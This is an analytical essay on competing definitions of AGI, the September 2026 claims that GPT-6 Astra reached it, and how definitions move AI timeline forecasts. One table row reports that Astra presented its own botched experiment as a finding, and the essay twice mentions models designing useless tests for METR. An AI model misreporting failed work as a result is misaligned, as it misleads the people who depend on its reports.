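People posed all five of the mathematical questions, and most were famous long before any AI could attempt them. In Heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis says that solving an equation or a conjecture is not enough, because the world needs groundbreaking new conjectures. 张 gives the example of Max Planck, whose formula for the radiation of hot objects already matched experiments quite well. Planck still kept asking why the formula worked, and concluded that energy comes in separate portions.

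The useless tests that models designed for METR are slight evidence that current models are weak at choosing problems. But the mathematical results do not show that AI cannot choose problems, because nobody asked the systems to. A fairly simple experiment could test this directly. Mathematicians could have models and graduate students each propose 100 research questions, remove the names, and ask experts which ones they would want to work on. Waiting 20 years to see which questions led to useful results would be a better test, but too slow to help define AGI now.

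Solving a problem may also matter less than what people learn from the attempt. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) describes a warning that Tao published on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement. Tao imagined a company using enormous computing power to solve the Navier–Stokes problem while keeping the process private, which would technically settle the problem but add almost nothing to mathematics. Mathematicians value such problems largely because attempts to solve them produce concepts and methods useful elsewhere. Defining AGI by counting solved problems would not measure this benefit. However, the work on the Jacobian counterexample shows that people can sometimes recover the understanding after a problem is solved.

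### General intelligence or genius?

If general intelligence required passing the Einstein test, almost no human would have it. About 1.7 billion people were alive in 1911, and one of them, Einstein, found general relativity. David Hilbert arrived at the equations at almost the same time, but he had heard Einstein lecture on the theory.

Hassabis can reply that he does not compare AI with a typical person. According to Heise, he defines AGI as having all human cognitive abilities, and mentions Picasso and Mozart as well as Einstein. Einstein had a human brain, so his work is evidence of what human brains can do. The definition is consistent, but it means comparing AI with the best people in history in every field. No one person has had the abilities of Einstein, Picasso and Mozart, so a system that met the definition would be close to what most people call superintelligence.

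Passing the test would not be enough to make a system AGI either, because a system with uneven abilities might rediscover general relativity and still be unable to plan a week's work or count the mugs in a picture. Hassabis wants an AGI to be consistent across all cognitive tasks, so when he said that a system which passed would be AGI, he was probably assuming that it would have the other abilities too.

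A definition of AGI could instead require the kind of originality that most people have. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A nurse who improvises when the right equipment is missing, or a child who works out alone that adding numbers in a different order gives the same total, has an idea of the first kind. Ordinary life depends on such ideas, and testers could measure how often people have them. The games in ARC-AGI-3 measure this on a small scale.

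Doctoral research falls between the nurse's work and Einstein's. Universities require a thesis to make an original contribution, and most theses do so by applying or combining known methods. The mathematical results of 2026 easily meet that standard of originality, though they come from a single field.

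## Claims that AGI has arrived, judged by each definition

Some people thought AGI had arrived well before the mathematical results of 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University said so in a 2023 essay. They argued, as Musser describes it, that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Predicting the next word well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability. This would not be true of people, since someone who loses language to brain damage can still play chess or do mathematics.

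The definition behind this claim requires only that a system can handle an open-ended range of requests. It sets almost no minimum level of skill and does not compare the system with any reference group. Every leading language model since 2023 meets this definition, so it gives no reason to call a later one the first AGI.

The economist Tyler Cowen declared that OpenAI's o3 was AGI when it came out in April 2025. Cowen offered a personal test, telling readers to ask the model lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, links to an earlier post in which Cowen used the term more strictly, calling the concept poorly defined and suggesting that a system unable to dribble a basketball cleverly was not general. O3 did not meet that standard, and it also did very badly on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so it could impress people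 in conversation and still have a large gap elsewhere.

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a *Nature* commentary that current language models already had human-level general intelligence. They required breadth and sufficient skill, but not a humanlike mind, nor perfection or mastery of every field, which no person has. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a machine to be faultless, but it leaves open how much skill is sufficient and whether a system that does not retain last month's work is broad enough.

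### Brockman, Altman and Huang

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age. He expected people to look back and conclude that AGI was created around this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying more firmly, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Brockman ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

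Brockman did not offer a test, but his remarks suggest two possible standards. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that he linked the new era to computer use, where a model operates ordinary software as a person does. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he instead predicted that AI would cross "most people's AGI threshold", but was not sure which model would do it ("maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model"). That standard would make AGI a matter of public opinion, which a survey could measure, but Brockman did not cite one.

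On a podcast two days before the launch (the date is from Sources' *Trailer*), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring its arrival would have no significance.

The two men therefore disagree less about the technology than about whether the announcement matters. Altman had already called AGI "a very sloppy term" in January 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, because some people would apply it to each of the five levels OpenAI uses to track its progress. In a later interview reported by Windows Central, he said the field had never defined AGI and might have passed it without noticing.

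On 6 September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, connects the announcement to Nvidia's own products, noting that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors and that 400,000 more were on the way. This was Huang's second declaration of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester reports.

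### Did OpenAI itself declare AGI?

The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) states that Brockman told reporters Astra qualifies as AGI. The headline of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes the quoted words to OpenAI, but the article makes a more limited claim, that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

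In its launch post, OpenAI calls Astra the world's most intelligent model but does not call it AGI. According to an account that Siegler quotes, a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, and Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) also concludes that there was no official declaration.

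On this evidence, OpenAI did not declare AGI, but its president said at an official event that he personally thought it had arrived. Statements that the company announced AGI go too far, though OpenAI is partly responsible for them because its president ended a launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

Other experts were unconvinced. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. Such failures would refute a claim that Astra can do everything people can, but not a claim that it can do most tasks. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney does not think Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition is a reason to withhold judgment, since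 it makes a confident "no" as hard to justify as a confident "yes".

### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, a week after the launch, the AGI Society compared the public evidence about Astra with tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game and Wozniak's coffee test to recent benchmarks for agents. The comparison also covered robotics, driving and automated laboratory science, which a chatbot's benchmark scores don't measure. The society found no generally accepted test for AGI, and nobody had tried Astra on several of the proposed tests.

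The society's most useful point is that a more capable internal model, not Astra, found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Astra then put the proof into a form that a program could check. The proof therefore supports the claim that OpenAI has AGI (Brockman's belief, as Axios describes it) more than the claim that Astra is AGI (how Huang's critics understood his post). Readers could easily count it in Astra's favour because OpenAI published it within days of both men's statements.

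The society does not apply this point strictly to its own table, where Astra's entry for both the imitation game and the Lovelace Test is "Prior GPT evidence". A newer model probably keeps most of its predecessors' abilities, but this is an assumption about Astra, not a test of it. It would be reasonable to judge Astra and the stronger model as one system if Astra could call on that model whenever it needed help and users had access to both through one interface.

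### The Marcus–Brundage test

The society's list includes a test with a fixed threshold and a deadline. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was optimistic about AI progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and leave the verdict to a panel of judges. In outline, AI would have to:

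- follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists
- read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- write engaging short biographies without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
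- write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a program can check

If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those stakes, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even.

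Three of the ten tasks require work that only a handful of people in the world produce each year. Because the threshold is eight, a system must do at least one of these three to reach it. Forrester's complaint that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence is therefore justified.

Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. After Astra's release he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them, according to a copy of his comments in *On Progress Toward AGI*. The case for two of the tasks has since become fairly strong. Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, although the task is to formalise any proof. It also learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people, but those games are far simpler than commercial ones.

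The bet, like OpenAI's Charter, refers to "systems" in the plural, so eight specialised programs could win it for Brundage, whereas Marcus's prediction was about a single system. The AGI Society describes eight successes as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, but by its own reasoning this is true only if one system achieves all eight.

### One claim under several definitions

In June 2026, a few months before these announcements, Aguilera Briones published DAF-AGI, a framework for judging definitions of AGI rather than AI systems. One part rates a definition on five criteria for how well it can settle a dispute. The other audits who wrote the definition, who gains from the result, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check it and who may revise it.

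The table breaks down the framework's results for the claim that outperforming a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks makes current systems AGI.

| Kind of definition | Does it certify the claim? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| A structured set of required capabilities | No |
| Psychological tests of mental ability | No |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | No |
| Economic value | Undetermined |
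| The view that AGI is not a yes-or-no matter | Declines to answer |

The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so these judgments do not cover Astra. The judgment on learning efficiency most needs rechecking, because leading models did badly on ARC-AGI-2 then and now beat the human baseline in unfamiliar games. The claim was also easy to confirm by measuring performance, because it covers "many" tasks, while most definitions require "most" or "all".

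The audit helps assess the September claims even without new ratings. OpenAI wrote the Charter's definition, has a financial interest in meeting it and has named no outside body to certify the result. The audit cannot cover Huang's claim because he did not supply a definition.

### GPT-6 Astra under every definition

The table judges Astra by the definitions discussed so far and by the standards implied by the arrival claims. "Undetermined" means nobody has run the necessary test or the definition has no usable threshold.

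| Definition | Best available evidence | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Writes, codes, proves theorems and operates software on request | Met | A much stricter meaning of "open-ended" |
| Median person on most cognitive tasks (Genewein and colleagues) | Beats untrained adults in many specialist fields and in new games | Met | A broad set of tasks on which it mostly falls below the median |
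| Minimal AGI: a typical person's cognitive tasks (Legg) | Leading models still make mistakes on easy visual questions | Undetermined | Astra's own results on easy tasks and on learning over months |
| Median skilled adult on most tasks (*Levels of AGI*) | GPT-5.2 matched experts on GDPval; no GDPval score for Astra | Undetermined | An agreed list of tasks with human percentiles |
| Ten faculties, each at least at the human median (Burnell and colleagues) | No profile of Astra | Undetermined | Good tests for all ten faculties |
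| 100% across ten mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5 scored 57%; no official score for Astra | Undetermined | An official score |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | 41.4% on AutomationBench; all its work for Epoch AI needed revision | Not met | Better results than professionals in most paid work |
| Nearly all jobs (Gubrud, Nilsson) | As above, and no body for manual work | Not met | Acceptable work in nearly every occupation |
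| Most experts at most computer-based intellectual tasks (Mollick) | Excellent in mathematics, weaker in long office tasks | Undetermined | Blind comparisons with experts in many fields |
| Transformative AI | Modest economic effects so far | Not met | A change comparable to the industrial revolution |
| Any skill a human can learn, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | 99.9% on short games with the Provider Adapter | Undetermined | Learning a profession as quickly as a person |
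| No tasks left that are easy for people but hard for AI (Chollet) | The search for such tasks continues | Undetermined | A long search, with rules set in advance, that finds none |
| Output its designers cannot explain (Lovelace Test) | Developers usually cannot trace how a model reaches an output | Met | A reliable way to trace it |
| Originality of a doctoral thesis | New results on prime numbers | Met, in mathematics | A discovery that the results were not new |
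| Finding relativity from old texts (Hassabis) | Astra's training includes relativity | Undetermined | An equally capable model trained only on old texts |
| All human cognitive abilities, consistently (Hassabis) | Very uneven results | Not met | No major weaknesses left |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | No confirmed success on any | Not met | A ruling by the judges |
| Conversation that passes for human (Turing) | Results from earlier GPT models only | Undetermined | A test of Astra |
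| "Generally smarter than humans" (OpenAI) | OpenAI names no tasks or reference group | Undetermined | A named group and set of tasks |
| Most people's AGI threshold (Brockman) | No survey cited | Undetermined | A survey |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Nobody can compute the score | Undetermined | Nothing, since the measure sets no threshold |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Presented its own botched experiment as a finding | Not met | Better work than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, for weeks at a time |
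| Superintelligence (Good, Bostrom, Genewein and colleagues) | As above | Not met | Far better results than any person or large group |

Astra meets four of the 23 definitions, fails seven and leaves twelve undetermined, though the counts depend on how one groups the definitions. So many are undetermined because companies test their models on existing benchmarks, few of which compare models with a representative sample of people on the same broad set of tasks.

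The most debatable "Met" rating is for the definition based on the median person. Astra easily beats that person if specialist tasks count, but if "most cognitive tasks" means everyday ones, such as keeping track of a family's plans for a year, the evidence needed to support the rating does not exist yet.

The verdict on originality is based on two results about prime numbers in OpenAI's launch post. Mathematicians had long known that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that figure to 240. Astra helped to lower it to 186. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. Both results extend existing research, as most theses do.

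Memory could decide several of the undetermined rows. An experimental feature of OpenAI's coding tool lets Astra keep notes and search earlier material when a task exceeds the amount of text it can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a workaround and leave the score for memory storage at or near zero. Burnell and colleagues, who test the whole system, would count it. Brockman took a similar view in the Stratechery interview, saying it is a detail whether a system stores memories in its internal settings or in a scratchpad, as long as it can learn from its user and adapt.

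Later models have strengthened the evidence in two rows without changing either verdict. GPT-6.2 has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but the benchmark's games still take only minutes. In the Charter's row, newer models do better on AutomationBench, but those Epoch AI tested in November still fell short of its standard for an employee.

The table also gives little reason to treat Astra as the first AGI. In OpenAI's own results, it scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.9, and three of Anthropic's models scored between 62.1 and 65.7. Astra was far ahead in unfamiliar games and some mathematics, but anyone who calls it AGI because of its overall breadth should probably call those other models AGI too.

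### Who is moving the goalposts?

Forrester says the biggest mistake independent experts keep making is raising the standard for AGI as systems improve. According to Musser, the field redefined the distinction between human and machine intelligence to keep the two separate after programs beat people at chess and Go, and did so again after chatbots appeared. He adds that the leading AI companies are now trying to erase that distinction.

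It is sometimes right to drop a test of general intelligence after a machine passes it. People thought chess required general intelligence because human champions can also hold a conversation and learn a trade. Deep Blue could do neither, so its victory showed that chess was a poor test. A sceptic who rejects a test in this way should be able to name what the machine still lacks, and ideally should have named it before the machine passed.

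Marcus did so. Forrester objects that he turned to his bet instead of *A Definition of AGI*, but the bet is older, so he did not invent its tasks in response to Astra. Choosing the harder of two existing standards is a milder fault than inventing a new one. ARC Prize's position is more awkward. Its co-founder Mike Knoop now considers invention the major remaining gap, according to Bauschard, and says that ARC-AGI-4 will focus on it, although most people might fail such a test too.

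Critics accuse companies of lowering the standard when it suits them. Brockman relied on a general feeling about an era and did not say that Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's Charter. Bauschard draws a comparison with the first smartphone, which began the smartphone era without having every feature of later phones. The comparison may prove right, but no test result available now could refute it.

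OpenAI has commercial motives for claiming AGI. Walsh says that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money, and Information Age notes that it was worth more than $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2025) mentions a debate inside OpenAI over whether a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare AGI, when a declaration would still have restricted Microsoft's access to its technology. However, motives do not determine whether a claim is true. Altman had the same financial interest as Brockman when he called the term irrelevant, and a well-known sceptic also has a reputation to protect.

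A fairer test is whether people stated a standard before the evidence came in and then applied it. Agüera y Arcas has used the same standard since 2023, and Marcus and Brundage have used theirs since 2024, although the two standards give opposite answers. Huang declared AGI twice in one year on different grounds, and Brockman did not use his own company's definition. By this test, the charge against the companies is stronger for the claims of September 2026, while the charge against sceptics fits the field's earlier history better. OpenAI could answer much of the charge against the companies by publishing GDPval results for its newest models and stating what score, on which occupations, would meet its Charter's definition.

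## How the choice of definition moves forecasts

The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October, ends its nine predictions for the following twelve months with "AGI 2027". Benaich scores his predictions a year later, but *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) asks how anyone can score this one, since it comes without a definition of AGI. GPT-6 Astra already met the loosest definitions when the report appeared, so under those the prediction was already true. If AGI has to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, the prediction will almost certainly fail.

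### Every task and every occupation

Two definitions that mean nearly the same thing can produce forecasts decades apart. One example is the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), for which the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had published at six leading venues. The survey, conducted in October 2023, repeated most of the group's questions from 2016 and 2022. Some participants estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

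Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the years in which the combined forecasts reached 50%.

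| What participants forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines better at every task | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| Every occupation fully automatable | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the researchers put it 69 years later. The groups were too large for chance differences between them to explain this gap. Participants were told to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, so deployment should not account for the gap either, although Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, say that full automation also requires it. More likely, "task" makes people think of something short, such as translating a page, while "occupation"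 makes them think of surgeons and chief executives.

Many of these researchers evidently had no settled view of the future that they could convert into a date once given a definition. Sarma and colleagues report that, even for a single definition, different ways of asking can shift the answer by ten to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues also mix up definitions. They attach the 2047 date to high-level machine intelligence described as doing most professions as well as a typical person, which is the wording of an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The researchers who gave that date were considering a much higher bar.

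### Newer surveys

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The question was fairly precise, so most of that 28-year error must come from the researchers' beliefs about progress.

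A more recent survey uses a stricter definition of AGI than most. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth round of LEAP, a regular survey of AI experts, of the public and of "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. In April and May 2026, LEAP defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

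- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms an employee at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, judged by how people performed in 2025.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' overall chance by 2050 is therefore only 40% (80% × 50%), though 2050 is easily mistaken for the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not. Their conditional probability reaches 75% in 2065, so the overall chance would pass 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because medians of different answers do not strictly multiply.

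The same panel also forecast when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The experts' median was 2030, two decades before their date for AGI. The definition of AGI also covers every other desk occupation, uses very good employees as the standard of comparison, limits cost and requires the panel's agreement.

### The two Metaculus questions

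On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, more than 1,800 people have forecast when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive, and a similar number have forecast when the first "general" one will. Each definition requires a single system to pass four tests.

| Kind of test | "Weakly general" | "General" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test hard enough to win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to unmask the machine |
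| Language or knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to | An average of 90% on questions from many academic subjects |
| Mathematics or programming | Better than three quarters of students on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems right at the first attempt |
| Games or manual work | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions |

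In October 2026, the median forecast for a weakly general system was September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. For a general system, the median was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The figures were the same in July, so they probably do not reflect the September releases. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* gave a median of September 2032 for a general system in March 2026.

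Some people think AI has already met or nearly met the weaker standard. According to Blockchain News (2026), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that only the Atari game remained. whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* calls the question resolved "in spirit" since 2020, when the language model GPT-3 and the Atari-playing program Agent57 appeared. But those were two separate programs, and the question requires a single system.

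*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) instead considers the conversation test the hardest, because it is the only one in which someone is trying to make the machine fail. It is also the hardest to settle, because the Loebner Prize was last held in 2019. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), closed in 2025 with the result "Ambiguous". Someone has to judge what would have won a prize that no longer exists, and someone has to run the Atari test, which few companies have a commercial reason to do. The forecast of September 2027 therefore depends partly on when people will run and judge the tests.

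A company could settle the harder question with a credible announcement. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, a system can qualify through a direct demonstration, a vote by a small committee, or a confident and credible statement by its developers that it can pass all four tests. Greg Brockman's remarks about Astra did not settle the question because he never mentioned these tests. The copy also requires at least 75% in every academic subject, a condition missing from the wording that Longterm Wiki recorded in March, so people may be forecasting different questions without realizing it.

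It is unclear whether the harder question is too hard or too easy. The model-car test could delay a positive resolution for years after AI can do most office work. But none of the four tests takes longer than assembling the car, and none requires a new scientific idea, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to run a project. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the question will be settled by a system the market's creator would not call AGI. Only a handful of people traded, so the estimate is weak evidence, but the concern that the question is too easy is reasonable.

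### Recent forecasts and what they forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, largely avoids the word AGI and forecasts a series of milestones instead. Todd lists five:

- **Automated coder:** can replace a leading AI project's entire software engineering staff.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** can fully automate AI research and development.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher:** is twice as far ahead of the project's best human researcher as that person is ahead of the median one.
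- **Top-human-expert-dominating AI:** is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial superintelligence:** is twice as far ahead of the best humans as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

These are clearer than "AGI", but "twice as far ahead" is ambiguous because the gap can be measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose the best researcher gets ten times as much done as the median one. If the gap is a difference, it is nine times the median researcher's output, and the machine must do 10 + 18 = 28 times as much as the median researcher. If the gap is a ratio, it is a factor of ten, and the machine must do 10 × 100 = 1,000 times as much.

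The next table sets forecasts from 2026 beside what each one is about.

| Forecaster | When | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April | Automated coder | 2028 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November | Minimal AGI, which does a typical person's cognitive tasks | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
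| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | November | AI equal to the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, researcher | November | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Experts in LEAP | April–May | AI better than very good employees in every desk occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

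Hassabis would test for AGI by asking whether a system can rediscover general relativity, which is a much higher bar than the one his colleague Legg sets. A headline could present them as disagreeing by a year or two, but someone could hold both views, expecting a system with a typical person's abilities in 2027 and one with Einstein's in 2029.

Forecasts also change while the definition stays the same. Kanchwala notes that earlier in 2026 Hassabis gave a range of three to five years, though other outlets reported longer ones. Patel explained a similar change in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, and AI's fast progress in mathematics was a major reason he now expects it sooner.

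Todd compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public expected much less progress than occurred, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Applying the same ratio to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years gives a range of two to nine years, although a ratio based on short forecasts may not hold for long ones.

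### One forecaster, three dates

An invented forecaster, Ines, can show how much of this spread definitions produce by themselves. At the end of 2026 she has three beliefs:

- AI falls short of a typical adult on 8% of everyday mental tasks, and this share halves every year.
- AI falls short of a 90th-percentile professional on 80% of desk tasks, and this share halves every two years.
- Once AI falls short on only 10% of those desk tasks, firms will hand over another 5% of all paid work to it each year.

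Omar agrees about the starting points and about firms, but expects AI to improve twice as fast.

| Definition of AGI | Ines's calculation | Ines | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a typical adult on 98% of everyday mental tasks | 8% → 4% → 2%, two years | End of 2028 | End of 2027 |
| Matches a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of desk tasks | 80% → 40% → 20% → 10%, six years | End of 2032 | End of 2029 |
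| Does half of all paid work | Ten more years | End of 2042 | End of 2039 |

Ines's dates vary by 14 years depending on the definition, even though her expectations about progress stay the same. Under the same definition, her date and Omar's differ by at most three years. If she uses the definition about typical adults and he uses the one about professionals, she says 2028 and he says 2029, so she sounds more optimistic although she expects slower progress.

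The share of tasks matters as much as the reference group. If the definition about professionals required 99.9% of desk tasks instead of 90%, Ines would need ten halvings instead of three, and her date would move from 2032 to the end of 2046. If it required every task, she would never give a date, because repeated halving never reaches zero. Forecasts based on definitions that include the word "every", as both of AI Impacts' definitions do, depend heavily on what the forecaster believes about the last few tasks.

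Ines's first two dates concern what AI can do, and the third concerns its use. Sarma and colleagues make the same distinction and add a stage in between, when products include the new abilities but the economy has not yet changed much. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. In Todd's comparison, most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve but correctly predicted that it would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

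### Disagreement that definitions cannot settle

Ines and Omar would still disagree if they defined every term the same way, and real experts do too. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In 2025, LEAP's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a question that left little room for confusion about its meaning. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

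Much of the remaining disagreement is about how fast AI will speed up its own development. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts now think this feedback loop could produce superintelligent AI as early as 2027. Better AI can shorten the next step of development by doing more of the research, but the remaining problems may be harder and take longer to solve.

A small change to Ines's model shows why this matters so much. Suppose the first halving still takes two years, but each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before. The time needed for *n* halvings is then:

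T = 2 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) years

| How each halving compares with the last | 90% of desk tasks (3 halvings) | 99.9% of desk tasks (10 halvings) |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long (r = 0.5) | Mid-2030 | End of 2030 |
| Equally long (r = 1) | End of 2032 | End of 2046 |
| A quarter longer (r = 1.25) | Mid-2034 | Mid-2093 |

When *r* is below 1, the total time stays finite however many halvings the definition requires, which is roughly what Good meant by an intelligence explosion. The three beliefs about feedback give dates only about four years apart for the 90% threshold, but more than 60 years apart for the 99.9% threshold. People who agree on when AI will match a typical adult can therefore disagree by decades about superintelligence. Forecasts on Metaculus fit this pattern. The median time from weakly general AI to superintelligence is 28 months, but the middle half of the probability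 runs from about eight months to nearly ten years.

The real value of *r* is unknown and may change over time. Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly, which favours a low value. But models designed useless tests for METR, and Bloom and colleagues find that each improvement in computer chips now takes far more researchers than it once did. Both findings count against a low value. Patel's and Erdil's dates differ partly because *r* is uncertain, and perhaps also because "full automation" is a higher bar than matching the best experts. Todd, writing before the releases of September 2026, gave about a 25% chance that AI able to automate AI research would exist before 2029.

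### What a resolvable question needs

A forecasting question is resolvable if people who disagree about the future would agree afterwards on whether the event happened. A question about AGI needs a definition of AGI, as well as a deadline, a judge, and a rule for what to do if a test is discontinued, as the Loebner Prize was.

Even careful forecasters find this difficult. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) recounts that early in the year she predicted AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems, she decided the prediction had failed, but she was less sure when she came to score it. Proving a theorem that deserves publication in such a journal is different from getting a paper accepted, and journals are slow.

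LEAP handles the vagueness of AGI by having its own panel vote on whether it exists. The panel can then consider evidence that nobody foresaw, but forecasters are predicting whether most panelists will say AGI exists, not whether it does. These two questions are easy to confuse. The comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute had to correct an earlier report that had misdescribed a question of this kind. Panelists may also raise their standards as AI improves.

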